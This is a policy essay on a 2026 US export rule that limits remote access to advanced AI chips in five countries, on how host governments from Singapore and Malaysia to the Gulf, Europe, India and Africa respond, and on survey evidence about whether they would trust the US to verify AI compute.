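The data-centre control also covers companies from Macau and from the other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

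According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the monthly reports must state the buyer and its ultimate parent, the chips' destination, the exact product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. BIS will get similar information about everyone else from their licence applications, so it could build a record of most new AI chips entering the five countries without inspecting any of them. A host government that wanted the same record would have to collect it separately.

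The exemption also gives American-owned companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence to buy chips that a nearby American-owned rival can get without one. West Germany and Japan made a similar complaint about nuclear inspections.

BIS will decide licence applications from the five countries case by case. It will presume approval for two groups of countries that the United States had already restricted over national-security or missile concerns, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). On paper, Singapore therefore faces a less favourable standard than some countries that Washington has treated as risky for much longer.

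There is a factual basis for singling out Southeast Asia, though it doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through the region.

### A low threshold

TPP, or total processing performance, is how BIS measures a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It can perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because each number is half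 as long.

The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s (12 million divided by 15,824). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 from TechCrunch. BIS adds up the chips in a single data centre or in several that share their workloads, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two connected sites.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s would cross the threshold once Chinese companies had access to about 8% of it. Satellites can't show who is renting the chips, so BIS needs customer records to enforce the threshold.

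The rule requires exporters to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in China owns or controls them. It also covers indirect customers, so if a Brazilian company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power may count towards the limit.

Law firms disagree somewhat about what happens if a data centre won't give enough information. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says BIS will presume the exporter knew of a prohibited use, while A&O Shearman describes the refusal as a "red flag" that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. Either way, a data centre that keeps its customer list private may not get its chips. An honest operator could have a good reason to refuse, such as a confidentiality agreement, and still look suspicious under the rule.

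The exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, would be harder to police. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so neither a location check nor a customer list would show what an operator was using them for. BIS would have to accept the supplier's report or ask for workload records.

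### Control over chips already sold

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a Thai data centre buys chips for local customers and three years later starts renting most of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs BIS's permission. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies even if the operator had nothing to do with importing the chips.

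Data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future chips. This gives the United States some of the control that host states fear from a kill switch, but through legal threats instead of a signal to the chip. An operator that defied BIS could keep running its current chips, at least until they needed American parts or support, but it might never get replacements.

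WilmerHale doubts BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress didn't pass it. Yet BIS now says one of its older rules had always covered exports made on behalf of Chinese companies, including where a Chinese company rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken this rule to report themselves.

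Buchanan and Keohane's standard of integrity requires an institution's actions to match its stated procedures. BIS may be right about the law, but a foreign operator that relied on its earlier advice has reason to wonder whether the current advice will last. The five governments also had no formal chance to comment before the rule took effect. BIS used an emergency-style procedure that let it skip the usual notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force.

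The timing made the rule look partly political. BIS issued it days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. An analyst told CNA that the rule could give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip" with Xi. If he traded the rule away, the five countries would have reorganised their data centres to suit a negotiation they had no part in.

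### Rewards for cooperation and penalties for evasion

When BIS considers a licence for one of the five countries, it looks at how well that country's own export controls work and how closely its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A company in Jakarta may therefore have a better chance of getting chips if the Indonesian government helps American investigators.

The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions or by putting companies and other organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods. Import restrictions could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The department can also add countries to the five, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, which gives governments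 elsewhere a reason to cooperate early.

This could make the rule more effective, but it makes cooperation harder to interpret because, in Hurd's terms, the licences appeal to a government's self-interest and the penalties are coercive.

### Nvidia's tracking software

The BIS rule relies heavily on paperwork, but Nvidia is adding a technical check by requiring specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tracking software Fleet Intelligence.

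Nvidia had described optional software of this kind in December 2025. A program on the customer's servers would read each chip's power use, how busy it was and any errors, and send the readings to a website run by Nvidia. The company could also estimate a chip's location from the timing of its messages. Nvidia said it would publish the program's source code and that the program could read data but not control the chips.

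If the compulsory software works the same way, operators can examine what it sends. But Nvidia would hold the data and the US government would do the auditing, so the host government would have no obvious role. Like other workload records, the readings could reveal much more than a location.

The software seems better at detecting smuggling than remote access. It could show that chips had left a data centre in Johor, but an operator could keep every chip in place and rent them all to a Chinese company. Nvidia would still need to know who the customers were and who owned them. The BIS rule gives it a strong incentive to ask, because it could be breaking the law if it ships chips to an operator that won't answer.

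A government that disliked this arrangement would have trouble negotiating over it. Nvidia can make the software a condition of sale without a treaty or any agreement with the host state. The host state could forbid its companies to install the software, but they would then probably lose access to Nvidia's chips.

### Singapore

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using advanced chips. He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act firmly against businesses that used the country to get around them, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* in The Straits Times.

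Wong's offer lets the Americans look for evidence, while Singapore decides whether anyone has broken its laws. A company that breaks an American rule may also have lied to Singapore's customs service, and Singapore can punish the lie without enforcing American law.

Singapore had already allowed one such check. In June 2025 BIS inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The inspectors examined goods and documents and checked whether the chips were being used as declared. Singapore's police and customs had been investigating the company since February over possible false declarations about servers. One former executive, the woman in the Nvidia espionage allegations, later received a warning for giving the police inaccurate information and can't return to Singapore. The police didn't investigate her for espionage. Megaspeed says its business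 is "legitimate and lawful".

The inspection didn't settle the suspicions, and Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed in November 2026. Checks inside Singapore miss most of the advanced chips that companies buy through Singapore, because those chips never go there. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong said his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using their chips, but much of the smuggling risk lies with the chips that go elsewhere. His offer is also less of a burden for Singapore because the inspectors would have relatively few chips to check.

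Singapore had less success when it asked the Americans for help. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said investigators had asked about Megaspeed's declarations on the movement of its servers. They also sought information from the American server maker Supermicro, but received very little. The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* reports that the home affairs ministry complained more bluntly that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests.

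American prosecutors may have had legitimate reasons to withhold evidence, since they had their own case against men with ties to Supermicro. Teo herself said that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons not to share information. But BIS got access to a company in Singapore while Singapore struggled to get records from a company in the United States. Singapore has asked for a more modest kind of reciprocity than counting the chips in American data centres, and Washington could offer it without giving up any control over exports.

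The June 2025 inspection is better evidence of trust than Wong's offer. It happened after BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and 17 months before the new rule, when companies in Singapore didn't generally need a licence for AI chips. Singapore therefore wasn't cooperating just to get licences. It may still have been protecting its reputation as a place to do business, or hoping to avoid new restrictions. Even if it trusted BIS to inspect one suspicious company, it might object to BIS collecting data on every chip in the country.

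### Malaysia

Malaysia has more to lose because it has built more data centres than its neighbours. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved investments worth 350.4 billion ringgit, and 123.5 billion of this, or 35%, was for data centres and cloud services. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the rule could reduce the country's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. In that case, data centres would suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction would be postponed.

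On 25 November Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg, "We will comply", referring to whatever rules the relevant country set (reprinted in The Straits Times as *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. This goes further than Singapore's position, because Malaysia would be helping to enforce an American list inside its own borders.

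But Malaysian officials haven't accepted all of Washington's claims. The United States said three of the blacklisted companies were Malaysian, while Malaysia says only two are. A week before Amir's interview, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies wanting American chips had to follow American rules, but that he hadn't seen documents proving anyone had re-exported them. He wanted Washington to share what it knew about the buyers, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially explained its requirements.

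When Johari requested evidence, his government was being asked to act against companies based on claims it couldn't check. If BIS shared shipping records or serial numbers, Malaysian investigators could test the claims themselves and rely less on American honesty. Johari's request doesn't mean he thought the accusations were false. He may have wanted to help catch the smugglers or defend Malaysia's reputation.

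Malaysia probably has reasons to comply besides the economic cost of losing chips. A loss of 0.19 percentage points would be fairly small for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. But record exports, helped by demand for AI-related products, contributed to that growth, and American import restrictions could threaten some of those sales. Malaysia therefore has a reason to avoid a dispute even if its data centres could survive one.

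Malaysia is also collecting more information of its own. Around the time of the rule, Johari said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. The government could compare the two to look for missing chips. If a site reported 10,000 H100s but used only enough electricity for 2,000, inspectors would have reason to ask where the other 8,000 were, although they might just be idle.

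### Brazil, China and the countries with weaker export laws

Brazil considered challenging the rule, although its officials reportedly showed little alarm. It has long objected to unequal nuclear rules while admitting inspectors, so it might object only to being on the list and not to monitoring.

China called the rule coercion. Chinese companies stand to lose computing power that they had been renting legally, or at least in what many lawyers considered a legal grey area, so Beijing would have reason to object even if it fully trusted BIS's data. Because the complaint is about the restriction, it is little evidence of whether China would accept American inspectors under a treaty that limited both countries.

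Thailand and Indonesia may find it harder to satisfy BIS because they have weaker export laws. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told CNA that Singapore and Malaysia have laws controlling strategic exports, Thailand hasn't fully implemented its system, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade rules. An Indonesian official who wanted to stop a shipment of chips to China might not have clear legal grounds. BIS could mistake the government's lack of legal power for an unwillingness to cooperate.

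Wihardja also said that Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay neutral and attract data centres from both the United States and China. BIS's rule makes neutrality harder, because a data centre operator that rents most of its chips to Chinese companies must ask Washington for permission, and one that screens them out may lose its best customers.

### Compliance without trust

In their public statements, Singapore and Malaysia object little to chip monitoring directly. Singapore offered to help with it, and Malaysia is introducing some of its own. They complain about a lack of American help and a lack of evidence, and both want their companies to keep getting chips. This suggests neither government rejects verification itself.

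It doesn't show that they consider the United States a legitimate verifier. Officials who want licences for their companies are unlikely to publicly accuse BIS of spying, particularly when BIS will consider their cooperation. Privately, they could be much more hostile or quite comfortable with the arrangement.

How these governments cooperate should reveal more about their trust in BIS than whether they cooperate. A government that trusts BIS and accepts its rule as legitimate might tell it about suspicious companies that BIS hasn't noticed. A government that is only protecting its supply of chips would tend to do no more than the rule rewards. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed before it knew that BIS was interested, which is some evidence of sincere concern about illegal trade. But it was enforcing its own laws, which it had reason to do whether or not it trusted American monitoring.

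For now, Singapore and Malaysia have too much to lose by refusing American inspectors. The best test of whether they accept the United States as a verifier would come if the rewards for cooperating disappeared. Washington might drop the licence requirement, as it dropped the Diffusion Rule, or Huawei might start exporting enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. If both countries still welcomed the inspectors, that would be strong evidence of acceptance.

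### What the five countries could do instead

The easiest alternative for companies in the five countries is to rent computing power from American cloud providers, which can bring chips in without a licence. Hendrichs thinks this would let businesses keep adopting AI but would damage the region's ambition "to be the place where the computing sits". Renting would also leave more of the region's data with companies that answer to American courts. A government worried about American surveillance could find that worse than applying for a licence.

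Buying Chinese chips would reduce a country's dependence on Washington, but it could bring the American penalties the country was trying to avoid. In May 2025, when BIS said it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules. Huawei would also have to supply enough chips, and the buyer would have to trust a Chinese manufacturer instead of an American one.

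Governments could also do more of the checking themselves. Malaysia could verify its data centres' reports and give BIS a summary, while keeping customer records in the country. Singapore could allow future inspections only if it gets help with its own investigations. Thailand could implement the export system it already has, and Indonesia could create one. Brazil could use the comment period to ask what evidence led to its listing and what it must do to be removed. These steps would give the five countries more control over the evidence, though BIS would still decide whether it was sufficient.

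The governments would probably have more influence if they negotiated together. BIS judges each government's cooperation separately, so Malaysia has a reason to look more helpful than Indonesia, and each may give up more than it would in a group. The four Southeast Asian countries could instead set up a joint inspectorate, in which Singaporean and Malaysian engineers checked each other's data centres, much as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants.

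Washington might reasonably worry that friendly neighbours would overlook each other's smuggling. It could test the inspectorate by asking it to find chips whose location Washington already knew. If the inspectors passed and BIS still insisted on having all the raw data, the host governments would have more reason to suspect that BIS wanted the data for something besides export enforcement.

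## Regional differences: surveys, the Gulf, Europe, India and Africa

Officials in Singapore and Malaysia have chip supplies to protect, so they are unlikely to say in public whether they trust the United States. Anonymous surveys avoid that problem, but no published survey seems to have asked officials whether they would accept inspections or monitoring of AI chips by the United States or anyone else. The best evidence comes from polls on related questions and the agreements governments have signed.

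### Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the closest poll so far on this topic. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States. It asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". In the median country, 55% had at least some trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China.

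The table gives the percentage with "a lot of" or "some" trust in 14 of the countries.

| Country surveyed | United States | EU | China | Own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 21 | 47 | 17 | 47 |
| Germany | 33 | 71 | 23 | 70 |
| Poland | 37 | 44 | 13 | 53 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 43 | 56 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 7 | 41 |
| South Korea | 58 | 53 | 21 | 55 |
| Israel | 70 | 54 | 22 | 72 |
| India | 64 | 44 | 27 | 89 |
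| Indonesia | 54 | 58 | 64 | 74 |
| Kenya | 62 | 58 | 61 | 54 |
| Nigeria | 79 | 72 | 79 | 46 |
| South Africa | 50 | 42 | 57 | 64 |
| Brazil | 35 | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| Mexico | 24 | 35 | 38 | 50 |

The EU's lead over the United States comes largely from Europeans. Nine of the countries are EU members, so their respondents were partly rating themselves. In the 15 countries outside the EU and the United States, the EU led in seven and the United States in eight, though several gaps are too small to mean much. A European verifier would therefore reassure Canadians and Australians but not necessarily Indians or Brazilians.

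Pew asked about regulation, not verification. Someone could trust Washington to write sensible rules for American companies and still not want American inspectors in a local data centre. Many respondents also knew little about AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about it, yet 62% trusted the United States to regulate it. Such respondents were probably giving their general opinion of the United States. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

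Opinions also depended on political leaning. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% of those on the left. The interviews began 12 days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, so most respondents were judging a new American government.

### How quickly opinions of the United States change

Pew surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026. The published results on the United States concern its general reputation, not AI. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of people who consider the United States a reliable partner has fallen sharply in many allied countries since 2022. It fell from 83% to 35% in Canada, from 83% to 39% in Germany and from 79% to 37% in Australia. Poland's figure fell only to 57%, and Hungary's rose from 59% to 65%.

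China gained from this. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) found, from the same survey, that people in only six of the 36 countries viewed the United States more favourably than China. Most or all of the interviews in each country took place after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, which probably lowered the US ratings.

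An older Pew question is more useful for judging how long distrust lasts. Pew has often asked whether the US government respects the personal freedoms of its own people. In Germany, 81% said yes in 2013. After Snowden's leaks, the share fell to 58% in 2014 and 43% in 2015. It was 35% in 2018 (during Trump's first term), 62% in 2021 (under Biden) and 34% in 2026. In Brazil, the share fell from 76% to 51% in the year after the leaks, but in South Korea it barely moved.

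Spying scandals can damage trust, but Germans' opinions have also swung by more than 25 points with a change of American president. A verification treaty would have to outlast several presidents. If it relied on the American government's reputation, public support for it in Germany could disappear after an American election.

Pew also asked people in 17 middle-income countries whether the United States and China interfere in other countries' affairs. A median of 75% said the United States does, and 45% said China does. This may count against American inspectors, since an inspection is a kind of interference, but people can apparently accept interference from a country that they think is on their side. Wike and colleagues found that 77% of Kenyans said the United States interferes, and 68% said it takes the interests of countries like theirs into account. In the Philippines, 75% said it interferes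 and 81% called it a reliable partner.

### What Southeast Asian elites think

Public opinion is a poor guide to what officials think, but the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys people who are closer to policy. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's online survey of 2,008 people in all 11 countries of the regional association ASEAN, conducted in January and February 2026. About 21% of respondents (roughly 420 people) worked for governments. The rest came from business, universities, the media, civil society and international organisations.

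The institute asked respondents how confident they were that each major power would "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance. Japan ranked highest, with 65.6% confident or very confident, followed by the EU (55.9%), the United States (44.0%), China (39.8%) and India (38.5%).

The American average hides a large split.

| Country | Confident in the United States | Little or no confidence |
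|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 56.4% | 25.6% |
| Vietnam | 48.9% | 28.3% |
| Thailand | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| Malaysia | 26.8% | 50.0% |
| Indonesia | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Singapore | 15.1% | 62.6% |

Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia were the only countries where distrust of the United States exceeded trust. Nine months later, Washington singled out five countries for chip licences, including these three, so the distrust came before the rule. Singapore's prime minister still offered to help with American checks the day after the rule came out. This is good evidence that a government can cooperate with a verifier that much of its elite distrusts.

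Elites and the public can also disagree. In 2025, 54% of Indonesians told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI, but only 25% of Indonesian respondents in that year's ISEAS survey of elites were confident it would do the right thing in the world. In 2026, 51% of the Singaporean public called the United States a reliable partner, while 20% of elite respondents were confident in it as a strategic partner and provider of regional security. The questions differ, but the gaps are large enough that Pew's figures shouldn't be used to predict how officials would react to inspectors.

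The reasons people gave for their trust may be more useful than the totals. Among those who trusted Japan, the most common reason (41.4%) was that it respects and champions international law. Among those who trusted the United States, only 20.9% gave that reason, while 32.5% cited its economic resources and political will and 31.4% cited its military power. These are reasons to think the United States could catch and punish cheats, but they are much weaker evidence that it would follow the rules itself, which is what Buchanan and Keohane mean by integrity.

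Among those who distrusted the United States, 35.0% feared that it could use its economic and military power against their country's interests and sovereignty, up from 26.6% a year earlier. In Indonesia the share was 51.4%. This fear is similar to the fear that a supplier could cut off a country's chips. When respondents who expected relations with Washington to get worse were asked what would improve them, the most common answer was US respect for international law and institutions (38.5%). That suggests they might prefer a verifier bound by a treaty, though they were not asked about one.

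ISEAS chose its respondents for their position and knowledge, not at random, so the results have no reliable margin of error. Its regional averages also weight every country equally. Indonesia has about two-fifths of the region's people but counts for one-eleventh of the average, the same as Timor-Leste, where 67 people took part.

### The Gulf: chips in exchange for American control

Neither of Pew's surveys included a Gulf state, though the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have made the most explicit bargains with Washington over AI chips.

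G42, the most important Emirati AI company, used to have close ties to Chinese technology firms. American officials worried that advanced chips or expertise could reach China through it, and in 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the Gulf. G42 then removed Huawei equipment from its systems, and its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two firms gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances.

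In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, 500 times the size at which satellites can reliably identify a data centre. American companies would run its data centres. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

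Saudi Arabia wanted a similar deal for Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement gave few details of these, so outsiders can't tell how much data the companies must hand over or who may see it.

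The US government has less need for inspectors if an American company runs the data centre, because the company already has the location and customer records and American courts can order it to hand them over. The UAE has therefore accepted closer American supervision than a location check would provide, at least on the parts of the campus that American companies run. Saudi Arabia has considered going further with a draft law, published by its communications regulator in April 2025, that would let foreign governments keep data centres on Saudi soil under their own laws.

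The UAE and Saudi Arabia have a reason to accept foreign control of their data centres, because they want to become major exporters of computing power and couldn't do it without American chips. They also rely on American military protection, so David Lake's theory that states accept authority in return for security could also explain their consent. But the timing suggests that the chips mattered more. American forces had already protected the Gulf for decades when the Emirati company G42 was buying from Huawei, and G42 changed course only when its access to American chips was at stake.

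The UAE has made a similar choice before. In a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing on its territory and got a clause entitling it to terms as good as any neighbour's. Saudi Arabia spent years resisting the same restrictions, so it may be less willing than the UAE to accept permanent limits, even though the two countries got the same number of chips in November 2025.

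Neither country has an elected parliament that could reject these agreements, and people there have little freedom to criticise them. The deals show what the rulers would accept for a large reward, but not whether anyone in the Gulf considers the United States a legitimate verifier.

### Europe: more independence, mostly on American chips

European publics have become much more hostile to the United States, but their governments have moved towards American rules on chips. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also said it would work with Washington to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised to try to make exports easier once the requirements were in place.

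The statement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and it didn't settle who would check compliance. The EU could agree to American standards but have its own officials inspect the data centres, much as Euratom inspected American nuclear supplies. The European Parliament would probably accept this more readily than American inspectors, given that it blocked the first SWIFT agreement.

Europe also wants more computing power of its own. A plan published by the European Commission in April 2025 would use public and private money to build up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. European operators could then keep custody of workload records instead of leaving them with American cloud companies. But most of the chips would probably be American, so Europe would still depend on American manufacturers for new chips, firmware and keys.

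Two incidents in 2025 made this dependence harder for Europeans to ignore. In May, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. In June, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. Gigafactories full of American chips would do more to address surveillance, the concern in the second incident, than denial of service, the concern in the first.

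The EU's AI Act shows that European governments accept oversight of compute in principle and are willing to have a common body supervise large training runs. Under the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would reach this threshold in about 29 days. The rule also covers American companies that offer such models in Europe, and the Commission can demand information and impose fines. The Commission relies mainly on developers' own reports, not on checks of the chips.

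Europeans disagree about whom to trust. In Pew's 2025 survey, 56% of Hungarians trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 21% of the French. A European verifier would also face opposition. Only 43% of Germans who liked the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those who disliked it.

### India: checks on Indian terms

India's leaders often talk about strategic autonomy, meaning the freedom to work with several powers without binding themselves to any of them. India has still accepted American checks when it could control how they were carried out.

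The oldest example dates from the late 1980s, when India bought an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The US government refused to sell it a more powerful model and imposed safeguards to keep India from using the one it did sell for weapons research. India responded by setting up a government centre to build its own supercomputers, and the first, PARAM, was ready in 1991. It ran on British-designed processors, so India had escaped the American restrictions without becoming self-sufficient.

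In 2009 India agreed to let American officials check what had happened to weapons it bought from the United States. Opposition parties called this a surrender of sovereignty. The government replied that the checks would happen only at times and places India accepted. India had won similar control over its nuclear inspections the year before.

More recently, India has been moving closer to the United States on AI. In February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a joint plan to build AI infrastructure in India. Relations then deteriorated, and in August the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. By February 2026 the two governments had agreed on the outline of a trade deal that included more trade in GPUs. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

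The Indian public would probably accept US-led verification. In 2025, 64% of Indians trusted the United States to regulate AI and only 17% distrusted it. In 2026, 47% said the United States interfered in other countries' affairs, the lowest share among the 17 middle-income countries surveyed. But 89% trusted India to regulate AI, more than in any other country Pew surveyed, so Indian politicians would have good reason to insist on Indian inspectors.

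India might want verification more than most countries, because it regards China as a rival and has little information about Chinese computing power. It would be much less interested in a system that checked India's chips but not China's, and such a system would revive its old complaint about the NPT.

### Africa: few chips but many votes

Most African countries have almost no AI compute to inspect. The continent has about 18% of the world's people but, by common estimates, less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. African companies and universities often rent computing power abroad, so records of their use are usually in European or American data centres. A verification system that collected customer records could matter more to them than inspections at home.

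The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy is mainly about development and calls for more data centres, better skills, African control over African data and a stronger African voice in international rules. In April 2025 dozens of governments at a summit in Kigali supported a $60 billion fund for African AI. These documents don't set out a position on verifying compute, which isn't surprising given that access to compute is the more urgent problem.

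African governments have little AI compute to inspect, so they would give up little by agreeing to inspections, but they also have little to offer in return for chips or training. A treaty could attract them by promising both, as the IAEA did with civilian nuclear technology. Without such a promise, they would help pay for a system that mostly protected richer countries from each other.

African governments could be more important as judges of accusations than as host states. They are entitled to ten seats on the test ban treaty's Executive Council, as many as North America and Western Europe. If an AI agreement copied that council, African members could decide whether an American accusation against China led to an inspection. The United States would then have a reason to care whether Kenya and Nigeria found its evidence convincing.

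In Pew's surveys, at least half of Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans trusted the United States to regulate AI, and at least half trusted China. Nigerians trusted either country more than their own government. But the three publics differ. In 2026, Schulman and colleagues found that 72% of South Africans considered China a reliable partner, compared with 46% for the United States. Within Nigeria, 82% of Christians but only 36% of Muslims had a favourable view of the United States, and the Muslim figure had halved in a year.

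The AU has its own reason to worry about Chinese spying. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. The following year the AU signed a cooperation agreement with Huawei. Either the AU's leaders didn't believe the report or they thought Huawei's help was worth the risk.

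South Africa also has unusual experience of being inspected. It built six nuclear bombs under apartheid, dismantled them and then, in 1993, invited IAEA inspectors to check its records and visit its former weapons sites. It had already decided to disarm and gained international acceptance by cooperating, so it was more forthcoming than a country under accusation would be.

### What best explains the differences

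Alliance with the United States is a bad predictor of public trust in it. Pew's 2025 survey included 15 countries that the United States has committed to defend through NATO or Pacific treaties. In the median ally, 34% trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 54% in the median of the other nine countries, which include India, Israel and Nigeria. Alliances seem to matter more to governments, since European leaders moved closer to American chip rules while their voters were losing confidence in Washington. But the UAE, which has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, accepted more American control than any of the European allies did.

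Colonial history doesn't explain much either. Kenya, Nigeria and India were British colonies, and Indonesia was Dutch, yet in all four more people trusted the EU on AI than distrusted it. Colonial memories might still influence officials, or make people resent an actual inspection more than their survey answers suggest. India's insistence on controlling the terms of inspections could partly come from this history, though Brazil and West Germany also bargained hard over theirs.

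There is better evidence that spying scandals damage trust. German and Brazilian opinions of the United States worsened sharply after Snowden's leaks, which included reports that the NSA had targeted both countries' leaders. Yet European police kept using the US Treasury's searches of SWIFT data, and the African Union kept working with Huawei. Spying scandals seem more likely to change the conditions governments demand for cooperation than to end it.

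All four regions depend on American chips, so that dependence can't explain why they behave differently. It does help explain why none of them has refused American conditions outright, as China could. An alternative supplier would make refusal easier, but the UAE gave up its Chinese option for something better, and India distrusts China too much to treat Huawei as a serious alternative. African governments have fewer political objections to Chinese equipment, so they might have more choice if Huawei had enough chips to export.

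Expected gain explains what governments have signed better than any other single factor. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were offered the most computing power relative to their size and accepted the most supervision. The EU tied its promise on security rules to easier access to chips, and India's cooperation has grown along with American offers. African governments have been offered little and have made few commitments. This pattern covers only four regions, so it is not proof. Washington may also have made its best offers to the governments it expected to be most cooperative.

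Expected gain explains less about how long an agreement would last. Distrust can stop an agreement only if the people who feel it have some power over the decision. The European Parliament can reject data-sharing deals, and Indian governments face an opposition that is quick to complain about lost sovereignty. Gulf rulers face much less opposition at home, which makes it easier for them to sign an unpopular agreement but also to abandon it for a better offer.

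A survey could separate these explanations more directly. Researchers could describe the same inspection to officials in several countries and randomly vary who carries it out, who keeps the data, whether American data centres are included and how many chips the country gets. If replacing the United States with an international body raised acceptance from 50% to 60%, a simple comparison would need about 390 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many government respondents as ISEAS found in 11 countries, but having each official judge several versions would reduce the number needed.

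## Mutual verification between the United States and China

By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China together had about 90% of the performance of the world's large AI clusters in May 2025. If the two could check each other, they could verify most AI compute without any other government having to accept American inspectors.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed to ban their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. To verify the ban, American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Magna, Utah. Both groups could check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors in a data centre can't tell what an AI chip is computing by looking at it, so they would need electronic equipment, and each side would suspect the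 other of using that equipment to spy.

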